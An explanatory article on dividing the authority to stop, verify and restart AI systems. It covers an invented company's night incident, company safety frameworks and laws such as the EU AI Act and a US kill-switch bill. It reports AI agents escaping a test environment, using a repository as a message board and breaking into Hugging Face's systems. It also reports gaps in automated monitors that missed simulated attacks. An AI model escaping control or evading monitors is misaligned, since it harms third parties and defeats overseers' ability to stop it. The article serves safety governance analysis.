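# Separation of duties and role design for the people who control AI shutdown

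## What does it mean to divide the power to stop an AI system?

Separation of duties splits a sensitive task among several people so that no one can complete it alone. Accountants use it against embezzlement, and security engineers use it to limit the damage that a dishonest or careless administrator can do. In AI shutdown, it applies to the staff who watch a system, decide to stop it, carry out the stop and later decide whether it may run again. A stop here means any deliberate interruption, from suspending one account to cutting power to a building. A pause is a stop that people can reverse quickly and with little loss.

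Dividing the power to stop an AI system has become a practical concern because companies now run AI agents, which combine a language model with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stopping an AI system is rarely one act by one person, although public debate about such events tends to treat it that way by focusing on a "kill switch".

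### A night at an invented company

At 3:10 on a Sunday morning, Marta, a night-shift analyst at the imaginary firm Fennick AI, sees that an agent has opened eleven accounts on a file-sharing site. The agent's job is to reconcile invoices for a hospital group, which doesn't require file sharing. Marta can read the dashboards but cannot stop anything, so she phones Joel, the engineer on call. Joel has the password to shut the agent down, but under company policy only the duty director may cut off a paying customer, and she is asleep. She picks up on the fourth call, at 3:42, asks two questions and tells Joel to go ahead.

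Joel shuts down the server on which the agent's program runs, sees it go grey on his screen and goes back to bed. At 3:55 a scheduler in the hospital group's own cloud account restarts the program there, as the hospital's engineers had set it to do whenever a server fails. Marta notices the new traffic by chance at 5:20. The second shutdown lasts until 8:00, when the account manager, on the phone with an angry customer, turns the agent back on. On Monday the team learns that the automatic cut-out never fired because an engineer had switched it off for maintenance on Friday and forgotten to restore it.

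Nobody at Fennick held "the off switch" that night. What people held, or should have held, were six separate powers:

- noticing trouble and recommending a stop (Marta);
- ordering the stop (the director). The recognised right to do this is stop authority, whoever has a hand on the keyboard;
- executing the order, which takes technical access (Joel);
- verifying that the system has stopped everywhere (nobody had this job);
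- restarting the system (the account manager, who had the access but whom nobody had given restart authority, the right to make that decision);
- granting a bypass, which is an authorised suspension of a monitor or automatic stop (the Friday engineer, who in effect authorised himself).

In a very small firm, one person may hold all six, but they are still worth distinguishing because each can fail while the others work. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes the general pattern from a legal perspective: the actor with the legal right to halt a system may lack the technical means, the actor best placed to see the danger may have neither the right nor the means, and the party that profits from the system may have little reason to interrupt it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but leaves open who may order a halt.

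Perez also has some evidence that the authority to stop an AI system and the technical capacity to do so can be missing separately. He used two language models from rival laboratories to code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 of them. In some of these, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. Mostly, what was lacking was the authority to stop when the harm was informational, economic or societal, and the technical capacity when the harm was physical or the system was an agent.

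The response to the real incident of summer 2026 failed in a similar way. According to OpenAI's technical report, security monitoring raised the first relevant alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that were using an internal software repository as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the repository had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. Evaluation work resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents began reaching the internet through the repository again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

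OpenAI eventually shut the models down in steps. It stopped the active evaluations after a new alert on 19 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July the company halted all training and use of the main model. On 29 July staff found one more low-traffic version of a model from that family and shut it down too.

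Detection worked in June. The weak points were the recommendation that followed, the decision to resume, and verification, which was still finding unresolved items six days after the first report that everything was off. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It now plans to clarify who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, and approve their restoration.

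### Where a stop can happen

Joel stopped one copy of a program and mistakenly thought he had stopped the agent. A language model on its own only produces text. When it "sends an email", it outputs a request, and an ordinary program with access to a mail account sends the message. The model and that program usually run on different machines, often owned by different firms. Perez identifies six places where someone can stop such a system.

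| Site | What a halt there achieves | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's output | No new text or instructions | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses a mailbox, a database or another tool | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deployer (the firm that put the agent to work) |
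| The agent program's server | That copy of the program ends | A new copy elsewhere; the model, for everyone else who uses it | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program, with requests to its tools already on their way | Model provider |
| The chips | The system loses its processors | Effects outside the machine; export rules govern who acquires chips, not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
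| The power supply | The equipment goes dark | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

The rows are not listed in shutdown order, and Perez does not regard the six sites as exhaustive. The OpenAI incident exposed another site, the channel the agents used to communicate with one another. A halt at any site does not undo what an agent has already done in the outside world, such as making a payment or changing a record in someone else's database.

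*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level and can execute a shutdown order there. Because control is so scattered, that owner may be neither the developer of the AI system nor the firm that owns it. At Fennick, the hospital group's cloud administrator was an intervention owner, but nobody had his phone number.

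The CSET researchers suggest that anyone issuing a shutdown order needs to know where the incident comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. A malicious customer of a commercial model is a fairly easy case, since blocking an address or an account may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader interventions at once, with their owners acting together.

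Stops also differ in how much they halt. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The switch blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that an agent needs.

When one organisation orders a stop and another carries it out, the stop can only be as narrow as the second organisation's controls allow. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

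### Terms from security practice

In its glossary of security terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrates separation of duties (SoD) with the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Stealing from the payroll then takes two people, and if one makes an honest mistake, the other may notice it.

A two-person rule is a form of separation of duties in which two authorised people take part in the same action. NIST's definition of *two-person control* requires each person to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised step. Two nurses follow such a rule when each reads the label and works out the dose before one of them injects a strong drug. If the second nurse signs without looking, only one person has checked the label and dose, even though both have signed.

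A quorum is the number of people, k out of n, who must agree before something happens. If a sports club's bank pays out only when any two of the club's five committee members sign, the club has a two-of-five quorum. It can still pay its bills when three members are on holiday.

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job requires, and NIST's *least privilege* extends the principle to programs acting on a person's behalf. A house-sitter, for example, gets the front-door key but not the combination to the safe. Marta's dashboard was read-only because of this principle, which is also why she spent half an hour on the phone.

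An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, whether by choice or because someone coerces or deceives them. A cashier who refunds purchases to her own card is an insider, and so is a cashier who is tricked into reading out gift-card codes to a caller posing as head office.

### Missed stops and wrongful stops

People can get a stop wrong in two ways. A missed stop is a failure to stop a system that should have been stopped. A wrongful stop is one made by mistake, out of malice or on false evidence.

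Perez illustrates both errors with the red stop button on an escalator. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once worried about the opposite error. It chose not to publicise its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

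Washington's choice shows the subject's central difficulty. Rules that make a wrongful stop harder usually make a missed stop more likely. In an AI company, the equivalent of the hidden button is a restricted password, an approval step or a second signature. Each extra person who must consent to a stop may catch a forged or panicky order, but may also be asleep, out of reach or unconvinced when a stop is needed.

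NIST acknowledges the problem in its catalogue of security controls. In the control on dual authorisation, which G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces, NIST recommends requiring two people's approval to defend against insiders. It also asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring this when public safety depends on an immediate response, but leaves them to decide how to weigh the two.

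How often each error happens with AI is hard to establish. In roughly 80 per cent of the incidents that Perez analysed, nothing stopped the system. This does not show that stops should be easier, because his source is a database of reported harms. It would seldom include a stop that worked early enough to prevent harm, and it mostly omits needless stops too.

The trade-off does not always hold, because a few measures reduce one error without adding much to the other. London's railway byelaws let anyone use an emergency device and fine those who do so without reasonable cause, which deters pranks without slowing a rescue. After the death at Davis station, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the stop button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One case proves little, but the campaign made the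 button better known without making wrongful stops any easier.

Organisations can also decide beforehand what staff should do when they are unsure. OpenAI now expects staff called in by a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, doubt had been a reason to continue. The method still depends on people answering their pagers, although The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the company's engineers were also building automated shutdown.

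Whether a shutdown needs a second person's review also depends on how much it cuts off. If Joel could have suspended the agent's credentials for an hour while the hospital's invoices waited in a queue, a mistake would have done almost no harm, and there would have been little reason to wake the director. A second person should review a decision to cut off the hospital's whole account.

### The power to keep a system running

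At Fennick, the more dangerous actions people took alone were the ones that kept the agent running. One engineer suspended the automatic cut-out without asking anyone, and one account manager undid the night's work with a click. Discussions of kill switches focus on who may stop a system, but a company that requires two signatures to stop it and none to restart it has safeguarded the less dangerous action.

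Operators have a strong incentive to keep an AI system running, because a halted system earns nothing and they may lose customers to a rival. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says that unplugging a machine locally is technically trivial, but that the incentives are against using a kill switch even where one exists. That is a reason to keep restart authority away from anyone whose bonus depends on the system running, or at least not to let that person decide alone.

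Some engineers would go further and require permission to run an AI system rather than to stop it. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that work only with a valid "operating license". Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, described to Hall a signal that every data-centre chip would have to receive each minute to keep working. Under either scheme, the system would stop if no one acted to keep it running.

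A scheme that shuts down an AI system unless someone renews its permission to run still leaves open who decides. Perez points out that its value depends on who renews the permission and on what evidence. If one engineer can send the renewal signal, that engineer can keep a dangerous system running. Requiring two people to renew prevents a single insider from doing this, but a missed shift or a fault in the signalling network could shut down a hospital's systems for no reason.

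## Who can stop a system at the leading AI companies today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules on who makes decisions about dangerous models. These rules are mostly about approving models, and few are about stopping them. They appear in frontier safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company intends to apply. Anthropic wrote the first framework in 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's policy by the research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed.

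Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it as of August 2026.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | In-house experts and, in some cases, outside reviewers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions and hear of the rest afterwards |
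| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The board |
| Google DeepMind | The Responsibility and Safety Council, among others | The Launch Review forum, for model releases | The framework's governance section names nobody |

### Permission to go ahead

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months. It describes the dangers of the company's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and whether plans to develop and release models may go ahead. This resembles a two-person rule, but the procedures and governance commitments in the company's policy don't specify what happens if the two disagree.

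The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, normally learns of the decision when the board does, after the two executives have made it. The board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the dangers that rivals' models already pose. An extra check is useful here because a company losing ground to competitors will find that argument attractive. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the trust also gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

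At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group studies test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but one person, the chief executive or a designate, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Management can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision or impose a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

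An adviser appointed by the person they advise is in a weak position to delay anything. The advice may still matter later, because OpenAI commits to documenting the group's reasoning, and a director who wants to challenge the chief executive could consult that record.

Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to trace. Its Frontier Safety Framework requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before a model goes on general release or is put to high-risk use inside the company. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph and does not identify that function. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and notes that there is little outside accountability.

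Google names some of the bodies elsewhere. Its *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases and that an AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that monitors emerging risks and reviews safety assessments. The Launch Review forum is probably the "governance function" for releases, but an outsider has to infer this.

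Staff below these levels can report concerns. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected breach of its framework. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and lets staff send them to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. These channels suit someone who thinks the company has skipped a promised test, but an analyst watching an agent misbehave would need something faster.

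According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its chance to do safety research. It now promises delays only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

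That argument applies to halting a whole research programme, perhaps for months. A company could still promise that somebody will switch off a misbehaving agent within the hour, since a rival gains almost nothing from an hour's outage.

### Stopping a model that is already running

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding rules on stopping AI in only seven. The three companies' frameworks also contain little about halting a model already in operation.

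Anthropic's governance commitments cover briefings, internal reporting, audits and changes to the policy, but include no procedure for stopping a model in use. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included a commitment to develop "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". The governance list in version 3.4 has no equivalent. Anthropic may well have such procedures, but an outsider can't tell from the policy who would be contacted in an incident.

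After releasing a model, Google may revise its assessment of the model in light of incidents and send any material change to the governance function for review. The review could lead Google to withdraw the model, but under its framework, nobody is responsible for suspending the model during the review.

OpenAI comes closest to an emergency rule. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the Safety Advisory Group can review it on a fast track, and its chair should coordinate with the chief executive or designate on any immediate reaction. This would be a workable way to reach a decision in an afternoon, but it leaves open what an on-call engineer may do before those two people have spoken. In the same version of the framework, OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority than having testers continuously attack its safeguards. Such attacks can show whether a filter holds, but they are a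 poor way to find out whether the director can be reached by phone.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which has procedures for judging how severe an incident is and which teams to notify. Response teams can act to contain the incident, but OpenAI's public summary does not name the role that may order containment or the one that may lift it.

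None of these documents makes clear who may order a running model to stop, but OpenAI has since changed the technical side of stopping one.

On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping models on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including jobs that generate material for training and testing, and halts that output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down, so a fault in the tool will interrupt harmless research.

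According to *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026), OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures include an alert that did not lead to the expected stop. Control Room would have helped with part of that problem, because a central register of running jobs makes stray copies of a model easier to find. In July, staff were still finding such copies days after reporting that they had shut everything down.

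The 35 seconds start after someone decides to stop, and in the summer that decision was the slow part. If OpenAI's responders use the full 30 minutes they now have to rule out a false alarm, the decision takes about fifty times as long as the shutdown. Some events trigger a stop without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI runs training on machines with no internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the safeguards the company published on 18 November.

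Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure. Stopping a model that customers are using is a separate task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards.

Anthropic also relies partly on software to detect trouble. Its automated monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, stall a risky action and alert a human, according to Axios, citing the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Anthropic tested the monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. It missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Dividing the authority to stop a system, however well it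 is done, does not help against an attack that nobody has detected.

### Who acted in the stops of 2026

Anthropic's largest known stop of the year began with a US government order. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, the US Commerce Department issued the order on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a news headline that Perez cites.

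The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. In effect, it was arguing that the stop was wrongful. Outsiders cannot easily judge that argument, because the government has published neither the directive nor a specific national-security finding.

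The models came back in stages. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and access resumed on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method in question. The stop took 90 minutes and the full return took 19 days, so the burden fell on those who wanted to restart. They also had a specific fault to fix first. This was closer to a proper restart procedure than anything in the three frameworks, although the two sides seem to have improvised it.

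In the Hugging Face incident, Hugging Face's security team was the first to stop OpenAI's agents. With help from its own AI agents, the team detected the intrusion and shut it out, but it did not know where the intrusion came from or whom to ask for a stop at the source. OpenAI had the means to stop the agents but did not trace the intrusion to them until four days later, and its evaluations kept running until 19 July.

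OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, Axios reports. This is the company's estimate of its own system, and it covers only the alert. Whoever receives the page must still decide to act on it. In June, the on-call staff had an alert and advised carrying on.

OpenAI's decisions in August were less urgent. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. It also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that it moved resources towards safety work. The new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026),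 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Constantin links the rewriting of the framework to Astra, an OpenAI model that had come close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. That label covers abilities that could open up a new kind of severe harm, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards during development as well as before release. In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. By August 2026 little time remained to do so. Under the existing rules, the chief executive or a designate decided whether to pause training, and the Safety Advisory Group could recommend a pause but not impose one.

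In September the company shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The frameworks handle this kind of stop best because staff have test results to discuss, a known person makes the decision, and the model does nothing in the outside world while they talk.

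OpenAI has since proposed extending that approach to models still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Applied strictly, this would make stopping the default, because a run could not continue without adequate documentation. It would also give considerable power to whoever judges the documents. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

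### Two people for access to the weights

Companies have been more willing to require a second person's approval for access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Protecting the weights helps a developer keep the ability to shut the model down, because anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't stop it.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for stronger security that included multi-party authorisation. No employee would have standing, high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware security device and get another employee's approval. They would then receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Anthropic called the plan non-binding but said many of its security measures were already in place.

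OpenAI now lists multi-party approval among the controls that protect its unreleased weights, alongside encryption and detailed logs. Google bases its security recommendations on levels from a 2024 RAND Corporation report. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and that level may include measures "designed to prevent unilateral access". For the misuse risks in its framework, Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against its own staff for now.

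The companies acknowledge that these safeguards have limits. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard then had to withstand. Its current policy recommends that, by the time AI can automate AI research, the whole industry should have controls that restrict even chief executives and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic does not promise to meet that recommendation unless others do.

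It makes sense to require two people to approve access to the weights but only one to pause a system. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, whereas a day's wait for access only delays a researcher's work. A mistaken pause also wastes time, but waiting for a second signature during an emergency may do far more harm.

Like access to the weights, restarting a halted model or switching off its monitor can usually wait for a colleague's approval, and can do serious damage if the person asking is wrong or dishonest. The frameworks contain no specific two-person rule for either action. The closest is a general OpenAI security rule that more than one person should review and approve changes to critical infrastructure. If Control Room counts as critical infrastructure, one engineer should not be able to disable it alone. The rule does not settle whether the same engineer could use Control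 Room to resume a job that a colleague had stopped.

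## What does the law say about who may order a stop?

Governments have mostly left companies to decide who may stop an AI system. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including statutes, international texts, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Seven of them contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to be able to stop one: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

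Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The other four concern a service or its use. Under California's act, for instance, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels marking content as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The count of seven stop requirements in forty texts somewhat understates the law's coverage. Thirteen of the forty are narrow American state statutes on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international texts, standards or company frameworks, most of them voluntary. Seven of the remaining fifteen have a stop requirement, although some of the enacted laws in the survey are not yet in force. The survey also found that none of the forty settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

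### How often does anything stop a harmful system?

Perez's incident study gives some idea of whether missing legal authority matters in practice. He used two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify reports from the public AI Incident Database, each without access to the other's answers. The classifications covered whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements between the models himself or by rules he had registered before applying them.

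Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents included. A withdrawal after the harm was over did not count as a stop. In the other 241 incidents, an institution usually stopped the system: a company withdrew its product, an agency or court issued an order, or a platform or cloud firm cut off access. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32.

In 340 of the 972 failures, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. In 506 of those 632, the technique already existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it.

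The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who sees such content as mainly a filtering problem would call many of these cases technical gaps. The two models also agreed on feasibility in only about 60 per cent of incidents, and when Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases they had agreed on, he changed five.

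Only 5 of the 506 legal gaps involved autonomous systems, while 30 technical gaps did. Six of those 30 involved software agents, and nearly all the others involved vehicles or robots. Six cases are too few to show what usually goes wrong with agents like Fennick's, and the total of 506 legal gaps is no reason to think that better law alone would make it possible to stop them.

### How the EU divides the job

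The AI Act's main stopping duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. It also covers general-purpose models, which other firms build into their own products.

| Provision | Who acts | What they may or must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14(4)(e) | The person the deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | Interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, which the provider must build in |
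| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Suspend its own use, and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator, if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed |
| Article 20(1) | The provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that does not comply with the Act |
| Article 79 | The national regulator | Require correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most, and impose restrictions if the company fails to act |
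| Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | Request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it |

A provider that ignores the Commission's "request" risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But this power only concerns whether a model stays on the market. No public authority may press the stop button on a running system, so in an emergency the Act relies on the overseer and the deployer to do so.

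The deployer is often badly placed to judge whether a system is dangerous, because it must monitor the system against instructions the provider wrote and usually can't inspect the underlying model. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system also generally becomes its legal provider. The company that built the system, and may still run it, then only has to cooperate and give technical access. As Perez observes, the duty to act can end up with the party less able to stop the system.

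The Act also does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. The overseer's button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", but the Act does not define that term. At Fennick, Joel pressed something much like a stop button, and the agent was running again within minutes.

The Act does, by contrast, specify how many people must verify a biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks faces out of a crowd, until at least two people have separately verified it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

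The second person is there to prevent a wrongful action, such as detaining a stranger on a false match. Article 14 has no similar rule for the stop button, so one overseer is enough to use it.

### Vietnam and Korea

Perez thinks Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns these responsibilities more completely than any other country's. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and deployers and users must record the incident and report it. State agencies can require a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

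Under a 2020 Korean act, the head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" before an incident occurs, to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could demand the use of a function that the company was never required to build. Because any agency head may ask for a shutdown, it is also unclear which agency is responsible for doing so.

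### American proposals and their status

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems, so the government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. An executive order that President Trump signed a week earlier provides for voluntary government access to new models before release, but it does not establish who may halt a model.

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every derivative they controlled. Developers would also have had to write down in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed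 a shutdown capability too. The bill would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown.

Two years later, on 18 September 2026, Newsom revived the idea in an executive order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). State agencies had until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms and ways of placing independent verifiers inside AI companies (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). The order does not require a shutoff (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The agencies' recommendations do not bind companies, so requiring them to build a shutoff would take a further law or rule.

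California and New York have each passed laws requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York's current version takes effect in January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a public authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model.

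The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The president signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It recommends internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, and contains nothing about halting a system.

Feldgoise and colleagues list the Senate bill S. 5417 among those that would require kill switches. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that in September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to let humans shut a system down in an emergency. By late November, Congress had not passed any law granting the power to stop a running system.

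### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, is more ambitious. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The Secretary of Homeland Security would require them to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend an account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down.

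The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor and loss of control, so the Secretary could sometimes act before anyone was hurt. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order, which makes this weaker than a two-person rule.

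After receiving an order, the company would preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. Homeland Security would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other technical review. Homeland Security would therefore order the stop and check the result, while the company would carry it out, which is a clearer division than the AI Act provides.

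The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Stopping first and arguing afterwards is reasonable in an emergency. But the official who issued the order would also be the first to review it, and a mistaken order could stand for a week before the company learned that its petition had failed. Perez adds that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming operation. The bill would let an official order a stop without settling who may authorize a restart.

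The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and that a covered system must be one the company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it would be harder to argue that OpenAI was already offering the model to customers.

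Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, which is slow for an emergency power. In the summer, only about two weeks passed between OpenAI's first relevant alert and the break-in.

Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership and his party takes control of both chambers.

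### Should a government be able to order a stop?

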